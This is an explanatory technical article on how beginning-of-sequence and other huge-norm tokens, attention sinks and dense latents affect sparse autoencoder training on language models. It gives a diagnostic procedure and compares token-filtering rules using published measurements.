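# Beginning-of-sequence tokens and dense latents in sparse autoencoder training

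## Background: sparse autoencoders, first tokens and latents that fire too often

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, and reconstructs them from a few learned parts at a time. Researchers use SAEs in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector per token through its layers. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Individual coordinates are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond in several unrelated contexts. The usual hypothesis is that the model represents many more features than the vector has coordinates, each as a direction, with only a few present at any token. If that is right, a method that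 reconstructs each vector from a few directions in a large set should recover the features.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on large models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million units on activations from GPT-4. But a few tokens, most often the first in a sequence, have activations so much larger than the rest that they dominate the training loss. Some of the learned units are also active on a tenth or even half of all tokens, although training is meant to produce units that are rarely active.

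### What an SAE computes

Let x be an activation vector with d coordinates, and let the SAE have n hidden units, or latents, with n much larger than d. In the baseline form that Gao and colleagues describe, the encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The matrix E has one row per latent and D has one column per latent; b and c are learned offsets. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so the entry zᵢ is either zero (latent i is off) or a positive number (latent i fires, with that strength). Row i of E is the latent's encoder direction, which detects something in x. Column i of D is its decoder direction, which the latent writes into the output x̂. All the decoder directions together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

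loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes firing by adding the sum of all latent activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the experimenter picks.

This L1 penalty is the oldest of five common ways to enforce sparsity, but it also shrinks the activations of latents that should fire. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each token. BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest activations across a batch of B tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets any value below it to zero. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and penalise only the first.

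L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and a latent's activation density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, so L0 equals the sum of all the latents' densities. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on Pythia-6.9B, which puts the average density at about 0.4 percent. All five methods limit L0, directly or through a penalty, but none caps the density of an individual latent. A latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0, and it can still lower the loss overall if it removes enough reconstruction error. The training procedure therefore allows dense latents, even though it is based on the expectation that each latent will fire rarely. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, use the conventional threshold and call a latent dense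 when its density exceeds 10 percent, about 26 times the average in the Pythia example.

The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than a constant guess at the average. Some papers report "variance explained", which is 1 − FVU.

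Both the loss and the FVU add up squared distances, so a few very long vectors can dominate them. Suppose that in a sequence of 128 tokens, one token has a vector 100 times as long as each of the others. Its squared length is 10,000 times theirs, so it accounts for 98.7 percent of the sequence's total squared length. An SAE that rebuilt this vector perfectly and guessed the average for the other 127 would have an FVU of roughly 0.02, which looks excellent. A ratio of 100 is realistic for some models and results from how the transformer itself works.

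### First tokens, attention sinks and massive activations

Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. In the models discussed here, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing comes before BOS, so its vector is the same whatever text follows.

Information moves between positions through attention heads. For each token, a head forms a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and every earlier one. It converts the matches into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of those positions' "value" vectors. Because the weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant, the head's weight must go somewhere. Xiao, Tian and colleagues, in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2024), reported that much of it goes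 to tokens such as BOS that carry little content, which are called attention sinks. One way to quantify them is to average the attention weight a position receives within each head, then calculate the share of heads in which this average is at least 0.3.

M. Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that a few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values at a few positions, thousands of times the typical size or more. These massive activations appear mainly at special tokens and delimiters, tend to occur at attention sinks, and hardly change with the input. M. Sun and colleagues compared the role of these activations to that of a bias, a constant that the model adds whatever the input.

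*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise in the Llama and Qwen families. Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and the feed-forward block works on each position separately. In the models studied, one or two early feed-forward blocks write nearly the whole spike. In Qwen3 8B, for example, block 14 of 72 does this. Later blocks add contributions two to three orders of magnitude smaller, so the spike stays in the running total until one or a few blocks near the end cancel it by writing the same values with the opposite sign. An SAE trained on a middle layer therefore receives the full spike in its input.

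The feed-forward block can do this because of its form. It multiplies two linear readings of its input with each other, and for the affected coordinates those two readings point almost the same way, so their product behaves like a square. For such a coordinate k, with h the normalised input,

output at k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where s is a unit vector and λₖ a very large number (unrelated to the λ in the SAE loss). A token whose vector lines up with s gets an enormous output, and for nearly every other token the projection onto s is negligible. The affected coordinates share almost the same s, so they jump together and keep nearly fixed ratios to one another.

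First tokens align with s because they can attend only to themselves. Attention at that position therefore reduces to a fixed linear map, which training has shaped to turn vectors towards s. Which token comes first matters very little. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary in first position, 99.77 percent of them produced a spike. Periods and newlines can also align with s, because early heads make them attend mostly to themselves, much as a first token does.

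Activation spikes produce attention sinks through normalisation. A standard transformer rescales each token's vector to a fixed length before each block. When a few coordinates are very large, rescaling shrinks all the others to almost zero. The ratios among the large coordinates are fixed, so every spiking token enters the next block as nearly the same vector and has nearly the same key. A head can learn queries that match this key whenever nothing else matches better. The value vectors at BOS are close to zero, so a head that attends there adds almost nothing.

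Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested the link by intervention. They first measured six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters and found that the BOS vector grows very long at about the same layer where sinks appear. The correlation was moderate, averaging 0.58, partly because one model has a nearly flat norm profile, so the intervention is the stronger evidence. In Llama 3 8B, they deleted only what the first feed-forward block writes at the BOS position. The BOS vector is normally about 100 times as long as the others, but with this deletion its length stayed within a factor of two of theirs. The share of heads with a sink at BOS fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero.

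That answers the question for this trained model, but not for transformers in general. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. An extra normalisation step at the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of sinks barely changed, from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function applied to each coordinate cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink measure to 61 percent. Neither change made language modelling worse. The two sets of results are compatible, because a network that develops spikes during training depends on them for its sinks, while a network trained without spikes forms sinks another way. Attention patterns are therefore a poor guide to problems in SAE training. A model with many sinks may have no huge activation vectors,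 so it is better to measure the length of the vectors directly.

The model's own blocks normalise their input, which limits the size of the first-token spike. An SAE trained on the raw residual stream receives the spike at full size, and its squared-error loss gives it even more weight. Gao and colleagues avoided this by first scaling every activation vector to unit length, but many SAE projects do not.

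The affected positions vary by model, and BOS is the most common. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identifies another kind of sink, distinct from the one at BOS, that appears in some models and is spread over several tokens.

### Two problems that meet in one direction

A huge-norm token is a position where the language model produces a vector many times longer than the median, whether or not anyone trains an SAE on it. A dense latent is part of an SAE's dictionary, and SAEs trained on the same model can have more or fewer of them. The two turn up in the same training runs, but a latent that helps reconstruct a huge-norm token can be very sparse. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found 62 latents that together reconstruct the huge-norm vector and fire almost exclusively at BOS. A latent that fires once per 128-token sequence has a density of 0.8 percent,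 less than a tenth of the usual threshold for a dense latent, so a search by density would miss all 62.

Dense latents fire on ordinary tokens. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found a latent that is active on 16 percent of tokens and tied to whether the next token begins with R. This latent does not need a huge vector to fire. The SAE comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. According to Delisle and Tan, Gemma Scope leaves out start, end and padding tokens but still has dense latents. Excluding these special tokens therefore does not eliminate dense latents. Researchers disagree about whether such latents reflect real features of the model or faults of training.

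The two problems are connected through the first principal component of the activations (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most after their mean is subtracted. When a few vectors are enormous and all point the same way, most of the variation is between them and the other vectors, so PC1 points along that difference. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a version of this for activations without the mean subtracted. If M is the squared length of the BOS vector and R is the summed squared length of all the others, one direction accounts for at least M / (M + R) of the total squared length. In the example of one vector 100 times as long as its 127 neighbours, this lower bound is again 98.7 percent, whatever the neighbours encode. Real models come close to this figure. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 97 percent of the variance.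 When they excluded the first position and refitted PC1, its share was 3 percent.

They also showed that a model can depend on this direction even when it carries little information about the text. Setting the PC1 coordinate of every token in Llama-3.1-8B to the overall average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61 nats per prediction, but setting it to the average for the token's position in the sequence left the loss at 2.60. The model therefore needs a spike at the first position, but the spike can be the same for every text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the position average raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, probably because tokens with huge norms also occur later in the sequence, at places that depend on the text.

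Dense latents are also linked to PC1, but for a different reason. Latent activations are never negative, so a single latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but not subtract it. If ordinary tokens vary in both directions along a line, the SAE needs two latents with nearly opposite directions, called an antipodal pair. The pair may have to cover most tokens, in which case at least one of the two latents is dense. Across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found one such pair that reconstructs most of PC1, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. Most of the other dense latents are only weakly related to PC1.

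"PC1" can refer to different directions, depending on which tokens go into the calculation. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, Delisle and Tan report that PC1 explained 77 percent of the variance over all tokens, but 15 percent when they excluded the first position and the special tokens. The first figure mostly measures the gap between special tokens and text, and the second measures variation within the text. A latent aligned with the first direction may fire once per sequence, while one aligned with the second may fire on every other word.

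## Finding the huge-norm tokens in a model

Running the language model once over a small sample of text is enough to find out whether huge-norm tokens will disturb an SAE. The answer depends on the model, layer, tokenizer settings and sequence length, so all four should match those used to train the SAE. To compare models, Delisle and Tan used 128 short passages, about 10,000 tokens in all.

### The check

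1. Run the model on the sample and save every token's activation vector at the chosen layer, with its position in the array and its token identity. Discard padding, the filler that brings the sequences in a batch to equal length.
2. Compute the length, or norm, of each vector. Plot the median and maximum norm at each position, then divide the largest norm in the sample by the median.
3. List every token whose norm exceeds ten times the median. For each token identity on the list, count how often it is huge and how often it is not.
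4. Compute PC1's share of the variance on all tokens, then without the first position, then without the first position or any special tokens. Refit the mean and PC1 each time.

Delisle and Tan's measurements of DINOv2, an image model, give a sense of scale for step 2. When the maximum-to-median ratio was 57, PC1 held 96 percent of the variance. Adding tokens that absorb the outliers lowered the ratio to 19 in one setup, where PC1 held 76 percent, and to about 2 in two others, where it held 4 percent. A ratio in the tens is therefore reason for concern, although PC1's share also depends on how many tokens have norms that large.

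The cutoff of ten in step 3 is a convention, and it matters only if some norms lie close to it. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median. At layers 7 and 18, all three removed the same 0.8 percent of tokens. At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs still removed 0.8 percent, but the highest removed nothing and left PC1 with 75 percent of the variance. The cutoff belongs in the gap between the ordinary norms and the huge ones, which a histogram of the norms on a logarithmic scale shows.

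Some papers look for large coordinates instead of vectors with large norms. M. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a coordinate as a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median coordinate. The ratio between coordinates is much larger than the ratio between norms. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest coordinate is about 2,000 and the median is about 0.2, a ratio of 10,000. But an ordinary vector in that model has 4,096 coordinates and a norm of very roughly 20, so the norm of the vector containing the largest coordinate is only about 100 times as large.

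It also helps to plot, at each position, the spread across the coordinates of a single vector and the spread of a single coordinate across texts. If the model produces the same spike for every text, the spread across coordinates is very large because a few of them are enormous, but those few vary little between texts relative to their size. In LLaMA2-13B, for example, M. Sun and colleagues found that the largest coordinate averaged −1,277.5 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 14.6. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) makes a similar comparison with whole vectors, plotting the cosine similarity between different inputs' first-token vectors at each layer.

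### What dropping the first position does

Delisle and Tan ran step 4 on six models, with sequences of up to 128 tokens. The table shows the percentage of variance that PC1 explains.

| Model | BOS setting | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Default | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Default | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No added BOS | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
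| Pythia-160M | Default | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Default | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Default | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Default | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No added BOS | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

In GPT-2, and in Llama-3.1-8B with its usual BOS token, the first position accounts for almost all of the effect. In Qwen and the two Pythia models, it accounts for only part. These models do not put BOS before the text, as *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out, so their first position holds an ordinary text token.

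The percentages understate the first position's importance in Qwen. PC1's share of the variance is so close to 100 percent that removing more than half of the spike variance barely changes it. The ratio of variance along PC1 to variance outside it, share / (1 − share), is easier to interpret. Excluding the first position lowers this ratio from about 770 to about 310 in Qwen and from 22 to 11 in Pythia-1.4B. If the variance outside PC1 stays about the same, the first position held about 60 percent of the spike variance in Qwen and half in Pythia-1.4B, and later positions held the rest.

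Counts of huge-norm tokens are consistent with this. The passages average about 77 tokens, so one huge-norm token in each would be 1.3 percent of the total. On a larger sample, Delisle and Tan found that huge-norm tokens made up 1.4 percent of the total in GPT-2, 1.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9 percent in Pythia-1.4B. If those passages were of similar length, that is about one per passage in GPT-2, one and a half in Qwen and slightly more than two in Pythia.

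Llama's clean result depends on BOS. Without BOS, PC1 still has 91 percent of the variance after the first position is dropped. By the same calculation as for Qwen, about 80 percent of the spike variance comes from the first word, which now has a huge norm in place of BOS, and the rest comes from later tokens that were not huge when BOS was present. Delisle and Tan do not identify those later tokens, so step 3 is meant to find them.

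*House of Cards* (2024) describes a similar shift in Mistral-7B. Without BOS, the massive activations appear at the first period rather than the first word. When BOS is at the start of the text, they appear there instead of at the period. If BOS comes after the period, they appear at both tokens. An SAE trained on text with BOS may therefore receive huge vectors at unfamiliar positions if someone later runs the model without BOS.

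### Gemma and the position of BOS

The huge-norm token in Gemma-2-2B is BOS. PC1's share is low if the tokenizer never adds BOS. When it does add BOS, dropping the first position lowers the share only modestly, but dropping the special tokens as well makes it collapse, so many copies of BOS must lie outside the first position. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found the same dependence in the largest coordinates of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have massive activations with BOS and none without it. The later Gemma-3 models keep some without BOS, but they are much smaller.

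Padding on the left would explain this, because the first position of the array would then hold padding for every passage shorter than the window, and BOS would come later. Delisle and Tan padded their SAE training data on the right. They do not say which side they padded for this measurement, but their token counts make it possible to check.

With a window of 128 tokens, turning BOS off shortened the Gemma sample of 128 passages by only 78 tokens. The other 50 passages must have been long enough to fill the window, so each lost its BOS and gained a token of text. Under left padding, only those 50 have BOS at the first position. Dropping that position would remove 50 of the 128 BOS vectors and cut the ratio of variance along PC1 to variance outside it from 3.3 to about 2.0. PC1 would then account for about 67 percent of the variance, the share Delisle and Tan measured.

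With a window of 512 tokens, turning BOS off shortened the sample by exactly 128 tokens, so no passage was cut off at the window's edge. If the passages were padded on the left to fill the window, the first position would hold only padding, and dropping that position should change nothing. PC1's share was 70.79 percent both before and after the position was dropped. Right padding would have put every BOS at the first position, so dropping it should have made the share collapse, as it did in Llama. Left padding is still an inference, but it fits the results at both window sizes.

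The token at index zero, the BOS token and the huge-norm tokens are therefore three different sets. They coincide in Llama-3.1-8B with default settings, so it is easy to write code that treats them as one. In Gemma-2-2B, BOS has a huge norm but often does not seem to be at index zero. Qwen-2.5-7B has no BOS, and index zero is only one of several positions with huge vectors. When Mistral-7B is run without BOS, the token at index zero does not have a huge norm. Only measuring the norms identifies the tokens that dominate the loss.

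### Which other tokens become huge

M. Sun and colleagues looked for massive activations in 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each and grouped models by where they found them. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the starting token has them. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or newline does too. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also appear at other delimiters, such as commas, and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of". The numeral "2" can also have them in some contexts, such as dates. The three sizes of LLaMA2 all differ, so a result for one size can't be assumed to hold for another.

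A list of token identities is not enough either, because a token's norm also depends on where it appears in the sequence. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or newline has a huge norm, and later ones do not. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in the Llama and Qwen models, the tokens that become huge in first position rarely do so further along. A filter that removed every period from LLaMA2-7B's training data would discard many ordinary vectors to catch one huge one per sequence. Step 3 therefore counts both the huge and the ordinary occurrences of each token.

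Differences in training explain some of the variation between models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compares models trained with and without BOS at the start of every sequence. Models trained with BOS lost their attention sink when it was missing at inference, while those trained without it formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first. Gemma-2 depends on BOS much as the models trained with it do.

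Llama does not fit this pattern. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removing BOS from Llama models weakens the sink at the first position only in the first two layers, while in Mistral the sink collapses. Both papers measured attention, not norms, but the models differ enough to justify running the check on each one.

### Layer and sequence length

The layer matters as much as the model. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share at every layer of Pythia-160M, which has twelve, numbered from 0:

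| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 share (%) | 9.8 | 21.0 | 59.4 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 45.4 | 64.0 |

In three copies of the model with random, untrained weights, the share never exceeded about 5 percent at any layer, so the concentration comes from training. In the trained model, the share rises, plateaus and falls, as it would if a spike appeared, persisted and then disappeared. But it rises again at layer 11, the last layer, so extrapolating from layers 9 and 10 would give the wrong value there. In Pythia-1.4B, by contrast, the share is 93 percent at layer 12 and only 11 percent at layer 23, the last.

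For some models, published work shows where the spike begins. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced it in Qwen2.5-7B to the feed-forward blocks of layers 3 and 4, counting from 0, and found that blocks in the last two layers cancel it. Delisle and Tan identified the same two early layers by removing the PC1 component from the feed-forward output. Removing it at layer 3 raised the model's loss from 2.58 to 10.11 nats per prediction, while removing it at layer 4 instead raised the loss to 2.70. Removing a random direction at either layer hardly changed the loss. An SAE on layers 0 to 2 of this model should therefore receive activations without the spike, although the norms at those layers are still worth checking.

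Sequence length affects PC1's share of the variance because longer texts do not contain proportionally more huge-norm tokens. Delisle and Tan measured this share at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, without adding BOS. It was 88 percent with 128-token sequences, 67 percent with 512-token sequences, and 33 percent with 2,049-token sequences made by joining documents together. The ratio of variance along PC1 to variance outside it was therefore about 7, 2 and 0.5. Each fourfold increase in length divides the ratio by roughly four, as one would expect if sequences of all lengths contained about the same number of huge-norm tokens.

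This dilution does not appear at the 512-token window in the comparison of models, because most of the passages were much shorter than 512 tokens. GPT-2's sample grew only from 77 to 100 tokens per passage, and its PC1 share fell from 96.7 to 95.6 percent. Because of the dilution, a check will overstate the problem if its passages are shorter than the sequences the SAE trains on, as with long, packed training sequences, and understate it if they are longer.

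## Leaving tokens out of the training data

The most direct way to handle huge-norm tokens is to delete their activation vectors before training the SAE. The language model still processes the full text, including BOS. Removing BOS from the model's input instead would give other tokens huge norms, as it did in Llama-3.1-8B.

Deleting vectors is easy, but it limits how people can use the SAE afterwards. An SAE's output can be worse than no output on a kind of vector that was missing from its training data, so anyone who runs the SAE needs to know which tokens the developers left out.

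### Choosing which tokens to drop

A script can select tokens by their position in the sequence, by their identity or by their norm.

Dropping by position means discarding the first real token of every sequence. The safest way to find it is with the attention mask, an array that marks which entries are text and which are padding. The first entry marked as text in each row is the first token, whichever side the padding is on. Index zero of the activation array is less reliable because it holds padding when sequences are padded on the left. Also, during text generation most software passes the model one new token at a time, so every generated token is at index zero of its own array.

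Excluding the first position removes one vector per sequence, which is 0.8 percent of the data with 128-token sequences and 0.05 percent with 2,048-token sequences. If that vector belongs to BOS, it carries no information about the text. If the first token is an ordinary one, as in Gemma-2-2B without BOS, the exclusion removes a little useful data. The larger problem is that it leaves in other tokens with huge norms. On 512-token chunks in Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position lowered PC1's share of the variance only from 67 to 55 percent.

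In GPT-2, where the first position accounts for nearly all of the effect, the rule makes the latents that most affect the model's loss more consistent between training runs. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs from ten random starting points, using only positions after the first. For each SAE, they found the 50 latents whose removal raised the loss most. On average, 40 percent of these latents had a close match in another run, compared with 5.5 percent for SAEs trained on all positions.

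Dropping tokens by identity means removing any that appear on a list, usually BOS, the end-of-sequence token (EOS) and padding. This catches BOS at any position, so it works for Gemma-2-2B even when padding pushes BOS away from index zero. It misses huge-norm tokens that are ordinary words or punctuation marks. In Qwen-2.5-7B and the Pythia models, which lack BOS, the list may match almost nothing. A sample of 100,000 Pythia-160M tokens with EOS between documents contained only 22 EOS tokens, and excluding them lowered PC1's share from 33.0 to 31.6 percent.

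Periods and newlines have huge activations only in some positions, so excluding them everywhere would also discard ordinary activations. Excluding every special token would remove the markers that open and close each turn in a chat model's input, which may carry information that a researcher wants to study.

Dropping by norm discards every vector whose norm exceeds a cutoff, such as ten times the median, so it targets the tokens that dominate the loss. The cutoff should be computed once from a sample of text and saved with the SAE's weights, because a median recomputed on each new input can fail on short ones. For example, if a prompt consists of BOS and one word, with norms of 1,000 and 10, the median is 505, so the cutoff is 5,050 and BOS is not dropped.

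The norm rule misses huge-norm tokens when the constant is too high for the layer, as 20 was at layer 30 of Qwen3-8B-Base. If the constant is too low, the rule deletes ordinary tokens with large norms. Printing the deleted tokens with their positions will reveal both mistakes. Because spikes exist only between certain layers, the rule deletes different tokens at different layers. A project that compares SAEs across layers needs a single mask, such as one that removes every token whose norm exceeds the cutoff at any of those layers.

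The norm rule is the best default for an unfamiliar model because position and identity are only indirect signs of a large norm. When all three rules select nearly the same tokens, as in Llama-3.1-8B with BOS, dropping BOS by identity is simpler and easier for others to reproduce.

### What released suites leave out

Developers of large SAE collections have excluded activations based on token identity or activation norm. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that they excluded BOS, EOS and padding tokens when collecting activations. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes SAEs for seven Qwen models, reports that the Qwen team removed activations with extremely large norms to stabilise training, but does not state the cutoff. These activations came most often from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially from the first token of a sequence.

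| Suite | Language models | Vectors left out of training | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | BOS, EOS and padding | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Start, end and padding tokens | Delisle and Tan |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Start, end and padding tokens | Delisle and Tan |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Extremely large norms, cutoff not stated | *Qwen-Scope* |

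The same list of excluded tokens works better for some models than for others. Delisle and Tan's measurements of the released SAEs imply that PC1 held about 2 percent of the remaining variance at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, but about half at layers 7 and 13 of Gemma-3-1B and about a quarter at layer 22. The variance along PC1 could come from a few large vectors that the list missed, or from variation across most of the text. A histogram of the vectors' norms would distinguish the two.

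Excluding tokens also changes how the data is scaled. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations by a single constant so that their mean squared norm was one. If they had left in one vector 100 times as long as each of its 127 neighbours, the constant would have been about nine times as large, and the squared error on ordinary tokens would have been 79 times smaller relative to the sparsity penalty. The same penalty setting would then have produced a much sparser SAE.

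In SAE training libraries such as SAELens, dictionary_learning and EleutherAI's sparsify, the configuration and data-loading code determine which tokens reach the SAE, and both can change between versions. The most reliable check is to intercept a batch of activations just before it enters the SAE and divide the largest norm by the median norm. A ratio in the tens means that huge-norm tokens are reaching the SAE, even if the settings are meant to exclude them. Checking several batches is better than checking one, because a small batch may contain no huge-norm token by chance.

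### What filtering by norm gains and costs

Delisle and Tan tested the norm rule on four models. For each model, they trained some TopK SAEs on all tokens, using three random seeds, and others only on tokens whose distance from the mean activation was at most ten times the median distance. They scored both groups on ordinary tokens alone and then on all tokens. They also measured the language model's loss after replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstructions, which is called splicing.

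| Model | FVU, ordinary tokens: unfiltered | Filtered | FVU, all tokens: unfiltered | Filtered | Spliced loss: unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0944 | 0.0930 | 0.0043 | 3.53 | 4.11 | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1287 | 0.1282 | 0.0091 | 0.0795 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0135 | 0.0167 | 0.0004 | 0.315 | 2.50 | 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.1739 | 0.1716 | 0.0440 | 6.44 | 3.04 | 3.77 |

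On ordinary tokens, filtering lowered the FVU by 1.5 percent in GPT-2, 1.4 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 0.4 percent in Pythia-1.4B. The gains are small partly because the huge-norm tokens use only a small part of the dictionary. In an unfiltered GPT-2 SAE, about 65 of roughly 3,000 working latents combine to reconstruct PC1, so filtering frees about 2 percent of the dictionary.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, filtering raised the FVU on ordinary tokens by 23 percent. Random variation between seeds probably does not explain the increase, since the unfiltered Qwen SAEs differed from one another by only about 3 percent in a related measure of error. The way the activations were centred may partly explain it.

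Huge-norm tokens shift the mean activation towards themselves. If a fraction p of the tokens lies at a distance Δ from the others along PC1, the mean lies pΔ away from the ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan's figures for Qwen give a p of 1.9 percent and imply a Δ of roughly 15,000, so the mean is about 280 units from the ordinary tokens. Those tokens vary by only about 65 units in all directions other than PC1. Subtracting this mean gives every ordinary token the same large offset, and deleting the huge-norm tokens afterwards does not remove it. In GPT-2 the offset is about 42 units, less than the variation among ordinary tokens.

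The constant offset takes up latents. In the unfiltered Qwen SAEs, an average of 27 of an ordinary token's 64 active latents had directions at least slightly aligned with PC1, compared with 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B. The SAE's learned offset could in principle absorb this constant instead, but with Delisle and Tan's learning rate and number of steps, each of its coordinates could move only about 6 units during training. The spike is concentrated in a few coordinates, which would have to move much further.

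If the filtered SAEs used the same mean, they had the same problem. That would explain why filtering did not help in Qwen, though not why it made the error worse. Anyone who filters by norm should recompute the mean on the remaining tokens before centring the data.

The mean also distorts the FVU by inflating its denominator. In Qwen, about 95 percent of the squared distance between ordinary tokens and the mean lies along PC1, mostly because of the offset, so an FVU of 0.0135 makes the reconstruction look far better than it is. With PC1 removed from both the errors and the activations, the unfiltered SAEs left 28 percent of the variance on ordinary tokens unexplained, and the filtered SAEs left 34 percent.

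### What happens on tokens the SAE never saw

The filtered SAEs did far worse when evaluated on all tokens. Their FVUs were 3.53 in GPT-2 and 6.44 in Gemma-2-2B, while always predicting the mean would give an FVU of 1. Nearly all of this error came from the huge-norm tokens. In GPT-2, the reconstruction error for a huge-norm vector was almost twice the vector's distance from the mean.

The filtered SAEs left out the spike and also added errors in other directions. Delisle and Tan's figures imply that the share of squared error outside PC1 ranged from 69 percent in GPT-2 to 99 percent in Qwen. This can happen because the encoder multiplies the input by a matrix, so an input with tens of times the usual norm produces latent activations tens of times stronger. A latent that detects some ordinary feature may overlap only slightly with the spike, but on such an input that is enough to make it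 fire very strongly. It then wrongly adds its own direction to the reconstruction.

Later tokens depend on the vector at the attention sink, so errors there affect them too. In GPT-2, splicing in the filtered SAE gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the unfiltered one. On a similar sample, deleting the PC1 component from GPT-2's activations raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.73, so using the filtered SAE everywhere was worse than removing the spike. In Qwen, deleting PC1 was worse, raising the loss from 2.58 to 8.44, while the filtered SAE gave a loss of only 2.87. Almost all of the filtered SAE's error in Qwen was outside PC1, so the reconstruction preserved the spike.

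Delisle and Tan trained on 5 million tokens and scored about 4,600 ordinary tokens per model. Filtering may be more useful in larger training runs, especially for the stability that the Qwen team wanted. One of Delisle and Tan's three unfiltered Gated SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B diverged, which is a slight sign of instability, but a single failed run could have many causes.

### The Qwen suite with and without the filter

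Released SAEs show the same failure. Delisle and Tan evaluated six of the Qwen team's SAEs for Qwen3-8B-Base on WikiText, first on all tokens and then without those whose norm exceeded a chosen multiple of the median. The table shows the FVU with a cutoff of ten times the median, which removed about 0.8 percent of tokens.

| Layer | k | FVU, all tokens | FVU, huge-norm tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
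| 7 | 50 | 1.02 | 0.240 |
| 7 | 100 | 1.10 | 0.208 |
| 18 | 50 | 0.225 | 0.329 |
| 18 | 100 | 0.149 | 0.277 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.074 | 0.283 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.063 | 0.241 |

At layer 7, these SAEs explain between 76 and 79 percent of the variance on the 99.2 percent of tokens that don't have huge norms. Including the huge-norm tokens in the test would make both SAEs look useless. It would also make the SAE with 50 active latents appear better than the one with 100, when the one with 100 is better on the remaining tokens, as it should be.

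At layers 18 and 30, excluding the huge-norm tokens raises the FVU. At layer 18, the SAEs reproduce enough of the spike to get a low FVU, but they add a lot of error in other directions. The SAE with 50 active latents has an FVU of 0.225, but with PC1 removed, its error is about 21 times the remaining variance on all tokens and about a third of it on ordinary tokens.

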